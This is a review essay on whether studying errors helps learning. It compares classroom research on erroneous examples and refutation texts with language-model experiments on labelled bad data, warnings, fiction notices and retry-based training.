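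### Why the reviews disagree about prompts

Self-explanation prompts, such as the question about Himanshu's factors, are meant to make people think about an example, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed. Alemdag and colleagues found that learners gained more from erroneous examples that came with such prompts, or with an explanation from the teacher or textbook, than from those with neither. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues found that worked examples in mathematics had smaller effects in studies with prompts, by 0.24 according to Barbieri and Silla. If that figure is on the same scale as g, as is usual in such analyses, it is half the average benefit.

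Both findings could be right, because they mostly concern different kinds of example. In the 2022 version of the mathematics review, 32 of the 40 articles used correct examples. Pupils can often follow a clear, correct solution without help, so a prompt may only take time they could spend on another example. But if nobody explains an error, a pupil may not see which step is wrong, or may not understand why it is wrong.

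The reviews also pool different comparisons. The mathematics review includes the experiments by Adams and colleagues and by Booth and colleagues, which had groups that practised without examples. It cites but does not pool three well-known studies of errors, by Große and Renkl, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, and Heemsoth and Heinze, probably because they compared erroneous examples with correct ones and had no group doing ordinary practice. Those comparisons are essential to a review of erroneous examples, but they can't be used to estimate how much examples improve on practice.

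Another problem is that prompts aren't distributed evenly across studies. Researchers who show pupils an error almost always ask them to do something with it, whereas many studies of correct examples just ask pupils to read them. Suppose there are 40 studies of correct examples, 10 of them with prompts, and the average effect is 0.55 with or without prompts. Another 10 studies use erroneous examples, all with prompts, and have an average effect of 0.25. Across all 50 studies, those with prompts average 0.40 and those without average 0.55, although prompts made no difference to either kind of example. Researchers can adjust for the type of example, but not for every other way in which studies with prompts differ from the rest.

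The finding from Alemdag and colleagues is more relevant to a teacher who has already decided to show an error. It also compares different studies, so it doesn't prove that adding a prompt would help. The mathematics review gives a reason to be sceptical of prompts for correct examples, but is little help in deciding whether to leave an error unexplained.

### A benefit that appeared a week later

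Some of the best-known evidence for erroneous examples comes from a series of experiments on decimals by largely the same researchers. In the first, *Can Erroneous Examples Help Middle-School Students Learn Decimals?*, Isotani, Adams and colleagues (2011) taught 255 pupils with a web-based program. One group studied erroneous examples, another correct examples, and a third solved problems with some support. All three groups improved, but the erroneous-examples group improved no more than the others. Misconceptions became less common during the lesson, especially in the correct-examples group.

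The researchers suggested that they might have presented the errors badly, and began redesigning the materials. The later experiment by Adams and colleagues compared erroneous examples only with problem solving, in which pupils got feedback on their answers. The two groups did not differ significantly on a test immediately after the lessons. A week later, the pupils who had studied errors scored higher (d = 0.62), which puts their average at about the 73rd percentile of the other group. They were also better at judging whether their own answers were right (d = 0.49), but they liked the materials less.

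McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, repeated the experiment with 390 pupils. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues report that the pupils who studied errors again did better on the delayed test but not on the immediate one. A benefit on only one of two tests might well be a fluke, but that is much less likely when a larger experiment finds the same pattern. Both groups had to explain the correct solutions, so being asked to explain can't alone account for the benefit.

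It isn't clear why the benefit took a week to appear. Adams and colleagues suggest that finding and correcting errors makes pupils think about decimals more deeply, and deeper understanding may fade more slowly. A teacher would probably underrate the method if they judged it by immediate results, as with error management training, or by how much the class enjoyed it.

The decimals experiments therefore give good evidence that erroneous examples can be better than solving problems with feedback, but much less reason to prefer them to correct examples. Of the three experiments, only the 2011 one included a group with correct examples, and it found no advantage for erroneous ones. The redesigned materials might have done better against correct examples too, but neither later experiment tested this.

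### Mixed results in algebra, fractions and biology

*Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra* (Booth, Lange and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with pupils using Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides them through practice problems. In the first, pupils who also explained worked examples developed a better conceptual understanding than those who only practised. The second compared kinds of example and suggested that incorrect ones, alone or combined with correct ones, might be especially good for conceptual understanding.

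In an early account of what appears to be the second experiment, 64 pupils explained twelve examples that were all correct, all incorrect or a mixture. On a test of concepts such as the meaning of the equals sign, pupils with the mixture averaged 72%, compared with 56% for those with only correct examples. The groups did not differ in solving equations or in reconstructing an equation from memory. This direct comparison favours including errors, but with four outcome measures, the chance of at least one significant difference by luck is up to about one in five.

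In a later algebra experiment by Barbieri and Booth (2016), neither correct nor incorrect examples had a significant advantage over problem solving, according to *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026), a review by the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that assesses education research.

A study of the fraction program described above also found no significant difference between examples with and without errors. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues assigned 75 undergraduates alternately to the version with errors or to one with the same six problems and no errors. Both versions offered the same hints and feedback. After 20 minutes, the students took an 18-question test similar to the one they had taken beforehand. They improved by 0.89 standard deviations overall, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .34).

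That doesn't mean the errors had no effect. The published statistics imply that students who saw errors scored about 0.22 standard deviations higher, which is larger than the meta-analytic average, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be anything from a small harm to a substantial benefit. The reported Bayes factor means the results were 2.8 times as likely if there was no difference as under the alternative hypothesis, which by convention is only anecdotal support. Students were also tested only immediately after the training, and the decimals experiments found no significant difference at that point either.

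Small samples are a problem for nearly all of this research. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.136, a simple experiment needs about 850 learners in each group, though a good pre-test can reduce that number. With 75 learners in total, the chance is roughly 9%. Even if erroneous examples had the same small benefit everywhere, most experiments of the usual size would find nothing significant. Those that did would tend to overestimate the benefit, because only an unusually large difference would be significant. This may partly explain the d of 0.62 that Adams and colleagues found.

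A biology experiment illustrates another way to overestimate the benefit. *Enhancing Conceptual Knowledge of Energy in Biology with Incorrect Representations* reports that students who found and explained an error in a diagram learned more than students who had a correct diagram. But students who find an error are probably more able or more attentive than those who don't, so comparing only them with everyone who studied the correct diagram makes the error look helpful even if it taught them nothing.

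### Do pupils pick up the errors they study?

Barbieri and Silla counted how often 192 pupils from the algebra experiment made the errors that the examples were about on their worksheets. Pupils who had studied displayed errors made fewer of them than pupils who only solved problems, and about as few as pupils who had studied correct examples. Barbieri and Silla conclude that some teachers' reason for not showing errors, the fear that pupils will copy them, is unfounded.

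The result is reassuring about exercises like this one, but the conclusion is too broad. Pupils knew from the worksheet that Himanshu's factors were wrong, had to explain why, and solved the practice problem straight afterwards. That is weak evidence about pupils who see an error without realising it is one, or about what pupils remember months later.

The same analysis examined how the examples helped. On a test of algebraic features, such as how the coefficient of x² affects the shape of a graph, all three groups with examples had scored higher than the pupils who only solved problems. They also made fewer of the targeted errors during practice, which accounted for part of this advantage. Correct examples seem to weaken misconceptions about as well as incorrect ones do, which surprised the researchers. The pupils who only solved problems had no systematic feedback, so the examples may have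 helped partly by letting the other pupils check their work.

Barbieri and Silla also looked for an advantage of displayed errors. Pupils who explained errors wrote slightly more about the steps of the solution, and pupils who wrote more about steps did better at solving equations. The estimated benefit by this route was small (0.06 standard deviations) and just short of statistical significance. There may also be no advantage to explain, because the analysis compared pupils who studied displayed errors with the other pupils who had examples, and these groups didn't differ reliably in solving equations.

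### Why the average is smaller than for error management training

Keith and Frese's average effect of 0.44 for error management training is about three times the average for erroneous examples. One likely reason is that error management training changes a whole session, whereas a pupil with an erroneous example does almost the same worksheet as a pupil with a correct one. The pupil also sees an error that somebody else chose, which the pupil might never make.

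The comparison groups also differ. Many of the erroneous-example studies used correct examples for comparison, and these already teach mathematics effectively. The advantage of error management training falls to 0.19 when the comparison group also explores. That is close to 0.136, but the similarity could be a coincidence, because encouraging people to make errors is very different from showing them someone else's.

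The tests also differed. Keith and Frese found a larger average benefit on hard, unfamiliar tasks, whereas Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues tested students on ordinary fraction problems with the same structure as those in the pre-test.

The learners and subjects also differ, since the experiments on decimals and algebra took place in schools rather than in software courses. We therefore can't conclude from 0.44 and 0.136 that making errors is three times as useful as studying them.

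A fair comparison would randomly assign similar learners to make their own errors, study someone else's errors, or study correct examples, then give them all the same tests, including a delayed one. Hartmann and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this for the first two groups.

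## Does it help to mark an error as an error?

Marking an error probably helps people, especially those who wouldn't have spotted it themselves. For language models, it depends on what the mark is for. Developers have had good results training a model on good and bad text with different labels, then requesting the good kind. Warnings in the training text that a claim is false or that some code is unsafe have mostly failed in small experiments, because the models learned the claim or the code anyway.

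### Highlighting the wrong step

In most of the classroom experiments described so far, pupils knew they were looking at an error. Himanshu's worksheet, for example, labelled his factors as wrong. Such experiments can't show how much the marking contributes, because everyone who saw an error also saw it marked as one.

In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), Große and Renkl taught people to solve probability problems and varied whether errors were marked. In the first of two experiments, some learners studied only correct solutions and others studied both correct and incorrect ones. The researchers highlighted the errors for some of those who saw incorrect solutions and left the rest to find them. Half the learners also received self-explanation prompts, which made six groups.

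In *The influence of the order and congruency*, learners who started with little knowledge did better with correct solutions only, while those who knew more did better when half of the solutions were wrong. Tsovaltzi, Melis and colleagues (2009) point out in *Erroneous Examples* that the stronger learners' advantage was limited to problems unlike the ones they had studied. Highlighting the errors helped only the weaker learners, presumably because the stronger ones could find them without it.

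The second experiment examined how people studied the examples. Incorrect solutions led learners to explain why a step fails, which correct solutions rarely do. But the same learners gave fewer explanations based on the principles of probability. Thinking about what went wrong may therefore leave less time for thinking about why the right method works.

The finding on highlighting makes sense because a beginner who can't tell which step is wrong may take it for a correct one, and a mark prevents that. This is a reason to mark any errors a teacher shows, but not a reason to show errors in the first place. Weaker learners still did better with correct solutions alone.

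A mark also doesn't tell the learner what to do instead. Tsovaltzi and colleagues watched 25 German sixth-graders work on errors such as that of Susanne, who adds 3 litres of milk to 4/6 of a litre of syrup and gets less than 3 litres of milkshake. The pupils clicked on the step they thought was wrong, and if they chose incorrectly, the program showed them the right one. They then picked an explanation from a list and tried to correct the step. Many couldn't correct it even after picking the right explanation. Some of them could solve ordinary exercises of the same type, so they apparently knew the routine but not how to correct a mistake in it.

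The researchers responded by writing feedback that gave pupils a reason to doubt the answer, namely that there can't be less milkshake than the milk that went into it. This feedback goes beyond marking an error and begins to explain it, which the next section discusses.

### Texts that state a misconception and deny it

A refutation text states a common misconception, denies it, and explains the correct view. One about decimals might read: "Many people think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7, because 25 is larger than 7. This is not true. 0.7 is seven tenths, and 0.25 is only two and a half tenths." An ordinary textbook would give only the last sentence.

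*Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) pooled 44 comparisons between refutation texts and other materials that taught the same content, mostly ordinary expository texts. The 3,869 participants were mainly university students reading about science. Refutation texts had an average advantage of g = 0.41, which would put the average refutation-text reader at about the 66th percentile of the other group. Only five of the 44 comparisons favoured the other materials.

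The true advantage may be smaller. One statistical method for detecting unpublished results suggested that ten unfavourable comparisons were missing, and adding estimates for them reduced the average to 0.28. Another method found no sign of publication bias, which Schroeder and Kucera consider a minor concern. But the six comparisons from dissertations averaged 0.11, while the 36 from journal articles averaged 0.45. Dissertations are usually available whatever their results, so this gap is a reason to take the estimate of 0.28 seriously. Even that is about twice the average benefit of erroneous examples.

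Refutation texts tend to be longer, but that doesn't seem to explain their advantage, which was 0.45 in the 18 comparisons where the two texts differed in length by less than a tenth. The advantage also lasted, averaging 0.43 in tests between eight days and a month later, compared with 0.39 on the same day. Readers therefore don't seem to have remembered the misconception and forgotten the denial.

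These studies don't isolate the effect of the denial, though, because the comparison groups never read the misconception. The 0.41 measures the advantage of mentioning a misconception, denying it and explaining the truth over explaining the truth alone. To find out what the denial adds, a researcher would have to show some readers the misconception without denying it, which few would want to do. Große and Renkl's comparison of highlighted and unhighlighted errors is smaller but tests more directly whether marking an error helps.

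The most popular explanation of why refutation texts work is that people never erase an old belief, so they have to learn to rely on the new one whenever both come to mind. Reading the misconception reminds readers of their old belief just as they learn the correct explanation, so they connect the two and are more likely to remember the correction when the old belief next comes to mind. If this is right, denying a misconception should help most when the reader already holds it. Schroeder and Kucera couldn't test this properly because 37 of the 44 comparisons did not classify how much the readers knew beforehand.

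### Labels that work as a switch

A developer who labels errors in a model's training data might want the model to learn both good and bad text and keep them apart, so that the developer can later ask for the good kind. Or the developer might want the model to believe the label, as a reader of a refutation text does, and treat the labelled claim as false from then on. Labels have worked better for the first purpose.

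Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a switch called conditional training. They began with a large collection of internet text and an automatic scorer, such as a program that estimates how likely a sentence is to be offensive. They put a "good" label before every sentence that scored well enough and a "bad" label before every other sentence. The model then trained on the text with its labels, and its loss was:

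L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(cᵢ, xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th sentence and cᵢ is its label. The loss is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, with the labels added to the text. Training still makes the bad sentences more probable, but only after a "bad" label. To use the model, the researchers started its text with the "good" label.

Suppose 70 out of 100 recorded answers to the decimals question are "0.7", all labelled good, and the other 30 are "0.25", all labelled bad. A model that learned this data perfectly without the labels would answer "0.25" 30% of the time. A model that learned it perfectly with the labels would always answer "0.7" after "good" and "0.25" after "bad". If the developer forgot to supply a label and the model generated its own, it would generate "bad" 30% of the time, and so would answer "0.25" as often as the first model.

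In their experiments on offensive text and personal information, Korbak and colleagues therefore prevented the model from switching from "good" to "bad" while it was writing. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which describes the same experiments, explains that they started the model after "good" and set the probability of both labels to zero.

The models were small even by the standards of the time, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. A program scored their writing by estimating the probability that each text was offensive. The average score was 0.0141 without labels and 0.0011 with them, about a thirteenth as high. The labels also reduced leaks of personal information and breaches of Python's style guide, and they helped when an adversary searched for prompts that would bring out bad behaviour. The same programs scored the training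 text and the results, so the models may have learned partly to produce text that these programs score well, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large reduction.

Korbak and colleagues also tried deleting the bad text instead of labelling it, and this was better at preventing breaches of Python style. Overall, though, conditional training gave the best trade-off between avoiding bad text and preserving general ability, which they measured by how closely a model's writing resembled that of the much larger GPT-3. A model can learn a good deal of grammar and general knowledge from an offensive sentence, and deleting the sentence removes that opportunity.

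In the experiment, labelling individual sentences or lines of code worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, which was the usual practice in earlier research. Using labels throughout pretraining was also much more effective than adding them during later fine-tuning, after the model had already learned from unlabelled text.

Renxi Wang and colleagues used a similar switch for agents, which are language models that complete tasks by taking actions such as searching the web. Developers often fine-tune agents on records of successful runs and discard the failures. In *Learning from failure* (2024), the researchers kept the failures and added a short text to each prompt indicating whether a successful or an unsuccessful run should follow. After training the agent on both, they prompted it for successful runs. It did better on mathematics and multi-step questions than an agent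 trained only on the successes.

These results are good news for anyone who wants to keep errors in the training data, but they aren't evidence that a model learns to reject an error. It learns to produce the error on request. (Inoculation prompting, which a later section discusses, uses the same property to limit the harm from examples of bad conduct.)

Some more recent work trains models on lessons drawn from failed runs instead of on the runs themselves. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes a method in which a second model reads the record of a failed run and the reason it failed. The second model then writes new training examples that teach the missing procedure, such as which tools to use in what order, and how to recover when an action has no effect. The agent trains on these examples, so it doesn't need a label to keep it from imitating the original mistake.

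### Code marked "do not use"

A warning in ordinary words seems likely to work at least as well as an arbitrary label. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text in which "do not use" is meant literally, whereas Korbak and colleagues' models had to learn the meaning of two new symbols.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested such warnings on Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. The training data mixed ordinary safe code with material about security flaws, such as code that lets an attacker tamper with a database. Enkhbayar trained some copies of the model on flawed code presented as correct, and others on the same kind of code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Enkhbayar then asked each copy to write code for tasks where such flaws are common, like querying a database or logging a user in, and counted how often the code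 had such a flaw.

| Training data | Outputs with the flawed code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as hacking in fiction | 23.3% |
| Only safe code | 10.0% |

The warnings made little measured difference, and Enkhbayar concludes that a model learns about as much from an example it is warned against as from a direct one. The experiment is too small to establish that. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/30, so there may have been only 30 outputs for each kind of training data. With 30, the warnings could plausibly have cut the rate of flawed code by as much as 27 percentage points, or raised it by as much as 13. The difference between training on descriptions and no fine-tuning could also be due to chance. But the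 60-point gap between the model trained on warnings and the model without fine-tuning is far too large to be chance, so the warnings fell far short of preventing the model from learning to write flawed code.

The copies trained on warnings also wrote a warning in every output. When asked for code, they usually wrote a notice not to use it, followed by code that nobody should use. A pupil who did the same after studying Maya's page would write "Here is a wrong answer: 0.25" in the test.

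This suggests that the model did learn to connect the warning with the flawed code, much as Korbak and colleagues' models learned to connect labels with sentences. But nobody supplied a "good" label when asking for code, and nothing stopped the model from writing the warning itself. The test requests were probably also similar to the training requests that came with warnings, which would make a warning the most likely way for an answer to begin. A follow-up experiment could block the warning, as Korbak and colleagues blocked their labels, and test whether the code improves.

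### Documents marked as fiction

Enkhbayar's experiment concerned what a model does, whereas Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, looked at what a model treats as true. Penman fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on short texts about things that don't exist, including 24 novelists and 50 made-up subjects from other fields. Each had a paragraph of made-up facts and five paraphrases of it. In one version of the training data, each text came between two strongly worded notices that it was fictional. Penman then asked the model about the novelists and the other subjects without showing it the texts again.

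After training on texts with notices, the model treated the content as fictional in 1% of its answers about the novelists, the same as without notices, and in 12% of those about the other inventions, compared with 7% without. In two longer training runs about other false claims, the model resisted the first claim in 22% of answers with or without notices, and the second in 0% with notices and 30% without. Averaged over all four, the success rate with notices was about 9%, no better than without them. Penman adds that Slocum and colleagues had already found in 2025 that disclaimers at the start of documents do little to prevent models from believing them.

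The test was strict, since an answer counted as believing the fiction if it added details consistent with it. Some questions presupposed the made-up facts and asked for a detail, and a model might go along with such a question while still being able to say, if asked, that the novelist was invented. But other questions asked about the claim directly, and a model that had learned from the notices should have done well on those.

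Refutation texts and the warnings in Penman's tests do different things, so comparing the 9% with the success of refutation texts doesn't show that people read warnings and models don't. A refutation text corrects a belief that the reader probably already has and replaces it with the truth. Three of Penman's four tests concerned invented people and things that the model had never encountered, so there was no truth to replace the claims with. The fourth used the false claim that Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. That race had a real winner, but the notice that Penman quotes only denies the story and doesn't say who won. A closer human test would be to have people read several accounts of an unknown novelist, each marked as invented, and take a quiz about the novelist some time later. They would probably do better than 9%, but they might well make some mistakes.

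Penman points out that models have no trouble treating a document's content as fictional when the document and its notice are in the prompt, so they can understand the notice. They fail to do this when they are trained on the same words.

### Why the loss can ignore a warning

The loss offers an explanation. A model has a reason to use a label only if the label helps it to predict the text. The decimals data from earlier show how much a label can be worth. A model that ignores the labels does best by giving "0.7" a probability of 0.7 and "0.25" a probability of 0.3. The average loss on an answer is then:

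−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) ≈ 0.61

A model that uses the labels can predict every answer with certainty, which reduces this loss to zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to use the labels until it has learned the difference.

Now suppose that every training text about an invented novelist carries the same notice. A model could predict these texts by learning that she won a certain prize, or by learning that she won it in a piece of fiction. Both versions predict the training text equally well, so they have the same loss. They would differ only when somebody asks about her without a notice, and the training data contain no such case. The model therefore ends up with whichever version training reaches more easily.

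That seems to be the version without it. Penman suggests that the number of tokens may matter, since the notice is short and the text is long, so most of the training is about predicting the made-up facts and hardly any is about the fact that they are made up. A notice at the end also comes too late to help with predicting the text.

The labels in conditional training worked because good and bad sentences occurred in the same collection, often in the same document, so a label helped the model predict which kind came next. Labelling each sentence rather than each document also kept the label close to the words it described and made it more accurate, since an offensive document may contain many harmless sentences. The models for which labels worked had about a sixtieth as many parameters as the one on which Penman's notices had no effect, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Neither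 Enkhbayar nor Penman tested whether warnings have more effect on much larger models.

If this explanation is right, a model will use a label to decide what to believe when the label has been informative elsewhere in its training. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), which Penman cites, provides some support for this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models learn to give more weight to information whose apparent source is reliable. A warning might therefore work better if the model had first seen many cases in which the right answer depended on the warning.

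### Putting the label into the training signal

Penman's own solution was to leave the documents unmarked and change how the model learns from them. After reading a batch of text, a training program calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and uses it to adjust the parameters. Penman built a small additional network, called Goggles, that modifies the gradient before the adjustment. It is meant to make the model learn "this is fictional" along with the facts in the document.

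To train Goggles, Penman first gave the original model a document, told it that the content was fictional and asked it questions. With this notice in the prompt, the model answered correctly, for example by describing a made-up polymer as fictional. A second copy of the model then trained on the same kind of document through Goggles, without the notice. Penman compared the two models' answers and adjusted Goggles to bring the copy's closer to the original's. The comparison also included unrelated questions, to keep the copy from calling everything fictional. After training Goggles on about 4,000 invented subjects, Penman froze it and used it on new documents.

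The model treated the invented novelists as fictional in 89% of its answers and the other inventions in 94%. Penman gives an overall figure of roughly 91%, although the four averages reported for the individual tests come to 88%. Scores on two general tests of knowledge and truthfulness stayed within the margin of error of the original model's. Another version of Goggles taught the model that a safety research organisation had planted the documents, and the model mentioned this mostly when asked whether the content was real.

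A simpler method did about as well in the two longer runs. Penman trained the model on the unmarked documents while also training it to match the answers of a model that treated the documents as fictional. The trained model resisted the false claims in 95% of answers in one run and 100% in the other. However, this method needs new questions and answers for every subject. Goggles takes about 190 hours of computing on a high-end chip to train, but can then be used on any number of documents.

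The notices in the annotated data stated that a claim was false, but no part of the loss depended on whether the model would later answer as if it were false. Goggles and the simpler method both measure this during training. People seem to apply the correction unaided when they read a refutation text, but a model apparently needs training examples in which the loss depends on whether it applies the label.

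The evidence for Goggles comes from one model of moderate size, and Penman trained only a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. Goggles also stopped working when the model learned more slowly than it had while Goggles was being trained. The method is promising, but developers can't yet rely on it to make bad training data safe.

### Describing the error instead of quoting it

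The warnings in Enkhbayar's experiment accompanied the flawed code. When the training data described the flaws without showing any code, the rate of flawed outputs was 33.3%, less than half the rate with warnings. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 30 outputs in each condition. We would also expect it from the loss, because training can't directly raise the probability of code that isn't in the data.

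Experiments on agents have found something similar without any training. An agent's earlier actions and their results usually stay in its prompt while it works, so a failed action is followed by an error message that marks it as a failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that such messages made small models more likely to repeat the failed action. Among a fixed set of possible actions, the average probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed action exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

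Gumaan then replaced the failed action in the prompt with an automatic description of what had gone wrong. This removed 76% of the increase without lengthening the prompt. Having the exact words in the prompt seems to make the model more likely to repeat them, even with an error message.

The six models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may well be better at using labels that mark errors. But some evidence suggests that leaving failures in the prompt can hurt performance for other reasons. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports experiments in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out chores through text. Deleting failed actions and their error messages from the record made agents more likely to complete the rest of the task. Adding failures hurt performance more than adding the same number of tokens of other text, so prompt length doesn't fully explain the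 effect.

These results concern how models read prompts, not how they train, and they qualify Penman's point that models understand warnings in the prompt. An eight-billion-parameter model can recognize that a document is fictional when a notice labels it as fiction, but a much smaller model can repeat its mistake even when an error message directly follows it. In both prompts and training data, describing an error looks safer than quoting it with a warning. With people, describing the error instead of showing it would often defeat the purpose, since a pupil can't look for the mistake in Susanne's working without seeing the working.

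## Does it help to explain or correct the error?

Explaining an error probably helps people learn from it, but in one medical experiment, errors followed by only the right answer impaired learning. Language models can do better after training on errors followed by corrections, and in the best-controlled experiment the improvement can't have come from extra correct text. Whether written explanations of errors help models is harder to tell, because a stronger model usually writes them and includes a good deal of correct reasoning.

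### What explaining does for a learner

Self-explanation means explaining material to oneself while studying it. Kiran Bisra and colleagues, quoted in The Psychologist, suggest that it makes learners "generate inferences about causal connections and conceptual relationships". It may also show them what they don't understand, so they can fill the gap or revise a belief that conflicts with the new material. To explain why Maya is wrong, for example, a pupil has to say something about the size of tenths and hundredths.

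Good learners tend to explain things to themselves without prompting, but explaining may not be what made them good learners. Experiments that prompt people to self-explain are better evidence. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich, reports that Bisra and colleagues pooled 69 effect sizes from such experiments in 2018 and found an average advantage of g = 0.55. That would put the average learner with prompts at about the 71st percentile of learners without them.

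The advantage is probably smaller for erroneous examples. In Clearing House Unterricht's breakdown, it averages 0.79 in studies where people read a text, 0.48 where they solved problems and 0.36 where they studied worked examples. Prompts to justify something, which the question about Himanshu's factors resembles, averaged 0.42, compared with 0.87 for prompts to elaborate on a concept. Other differences between the studies may explain these gaps, but both gaps suggest that 0.55 is too high an estimate for a worksheet like Himanshu's.

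A teacher could save time by simply explaining the error to the class. ZME Science (2018) reports that in Bisra's meta-analysis, people who explained the material themselves learned more than people who received an instructor's explanation. For mathematics, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found that prompts brought small to moderate gains on tests straight after the lesson. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues recommend asking learners why common misconceptions are wrong, as well as why correct information is right. They also want more research on how to use prompts in classrooms. (The reviews that disagree about prompts for worked examples came up earlier.)

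Prompts don't help much if the learner can't produce a reasonable explanation. For a dissertation, Nicole Heitzmann tested prompts on erroneous examples in medicine, nursing and teaching, and the results differed between the fields. Prompts sometimes didn't help and could even do harm, at least in fields where there is less scientific knowledge to draw on and people are less used to citing it. For example, a trainee teacher explaining why a colleague lost control of a class can't appeal to anything as definite as place value.

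It may be possible to teach people how to explain errors. *Learning from errors?* describes an experiment in which Chinese medical students learned to elaborate on erroneous examples in statistics. They did better than the comparison group on both an immediate and a delayed test. But that group had no training at all, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional instruction.

### When only the right answer follows the error

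A correction gives the right answer, while an explanation also shows why the wrong one is wrong. Kopp, Stark and colleagues (2009) compared the two in *Do worked examples foster medical students' diagnostic knowledge of hyperthyroidism?* They randomly divided 124 medical students into four groups, who studied worked examples about diagnosing an overactive thyroid. Two groups saw examples with errors and two saw examples without. In each pair, one group's feedback gave only the correct result, and the other's also explained it.

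Kopp, Stark and Fischer (2008) had earlier used the same approach for high blood pressure. Erroneous examples with elaborated feedback were the most effective combination, but erroneous examples impaired learning when the feedback gave only the correct result. The thyroid experiment reproduced the main findings, and Stark, Kopp and Fischer published the two experiments together in 2011.

A diagnosis depends on several inferences, so a student who learns only that it was wrong may not know which inference was wrong. That might explain why the correct result was not enough. The harm might not extend to simple errors like Maya's, where the right answer gives a fairly strong hint about what went wrong.

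The groups without errors make it possible to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the feedback. Elaborated feedback contains extra correct information, which might help students whatever examples they study. But in the blood pressure experiment, students with elaborated feedback learned more from examples with errors than from examples without, so the errors themselves seem to have helped. The experiments on language models described below each lack at least one of these four groups, which makes their results harder to interpret.

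### False starts in training data

The retry data that Ye and colleagues used contain corrections but no explanations. A computer program generated the problems, which consist of quantities that depend on one another. A much simplified problem might say that a shop has 3 red pens, 4 blue pens, as many green pens as red and blue ones together, and twice as many black pens as green ones. The question is how many black pens it has. A retry record for this problem would look something like this:

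> Red pens: 3. Black pens: (go back). Blue pens: 4. Green pens: 3 + 4 = 7. Black pens: 2 × 7 = 14.

The words in brackets stand for a special marker. The error is starting on the black pens before working out how many green ones there are. Ye and colleagues chose this kind of error because skipping ahead is the most common mistake models make on these problems.

Before each step, the program inserted a false start with a fixed probability, called the retry rate. After each false start, it inserted another with the same probability. At the highest rate, 0.5, solutions therefore averaged one false start per step (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1). The researchers pretrained a separate model at each rate, all on the same number of tokens. Since false starts take up tokens, models with higher retry rates were trained on fewer problems.

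They did better anyway. In one set of experiments, the training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. On those, a model trained only on error-free solutions answered 78% correctly, and a model trained with a retry rate of 0.5 answered 94%. The second model had seen less correct text, so the improvement must have come from the false starts and their corrections.

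This is the clearest evidence that errors in training data can help a language model. But the problems are artificial, with simplified arithmetic and no need for common sense. The program also had an exact record of which steps were wrong, which a developer working with ordinary mathematics text usually doesn't have.

### Why the models didn't copy the errors

Ye and colleagues also trained models with the false starts masked, so that the models weren't trained to write them. At a retry rate of 0.5, average accuracy across all the tests was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without, compared with 91.8% for training without errors. The models apparently didn't need to practise writing errors to benefit from them, and practising barely lowered their accuracy.

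This is because the false starts were spread over many different wrong quantities. In an example from Ye and colleagues, two quantities are ready to calculate at a given step and eight are not. Even if half of the training records have a false start at that step, each correct quantity comes next in 25% of all records and each wrong one in about 6%. A model that writes the most probable continuation will still choose a correct quantity. With a retry rate of 0.2, models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. At 0.5, they went back two to four times, and masking reduced this number.

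Masking would probably matter more for errors like Maya's. Nearly everybody with her misconception gives the same wrong answer, so the probability of a wrong answer would not be spread over many different ones. If half the records began with that answer, the model would be as likely to write it as to write the right answer. It would then have to rely on correcting itself.

False starts could help even when they weren't real errors. In another version, the program inserted a quantity from later in the solution without checking whether the model could already calculate it. At a retry rate of 0.1, this raised average accuracy to 95.5%, slightly more than genuine errors did at the same rate. But at 0.5, it reduced accuracy to 74.6%, far below the result without errors. One plausible reason is that the training data then contained too many good steps marked as mistakes.

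### Can a model learn to correct itself later?

Developers usually start with a pretrained model, so they would like to add the ability to correct errors later. Ye and colleagues found that the ability to recognise errors is much easier to add than the ability to correct them. With a small adjustment to a model that had seen only correct solutions, they could tell from its internal activity, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity was ready to be calculated.

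They then made the model try again whenever this detector found an error. On the hardest of the medium-length problems, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. The 99% figure is misleading because it covers all quantities, most of which the model would never have chosen by mistake. The detector caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes, and when it did catch one, the model's next attempt could be better only by chance.

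Next, they fine-tuned the error-free model on retry data. One method, low-rank fine-tuning, saves computing power by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a much smaller number of added ones. At a retry rate of 0.2, the best version had an average accuracy of 92.9%, barely above the 91.8% it started from, and the version with the fewest added parameters fell to 85.2%. Fine-tuning all the parameters raised the average to 96.9%, but took as many tokens of retry data as the original pretraining. Pretraining on retry data for the same total number of tokens worked about as well.

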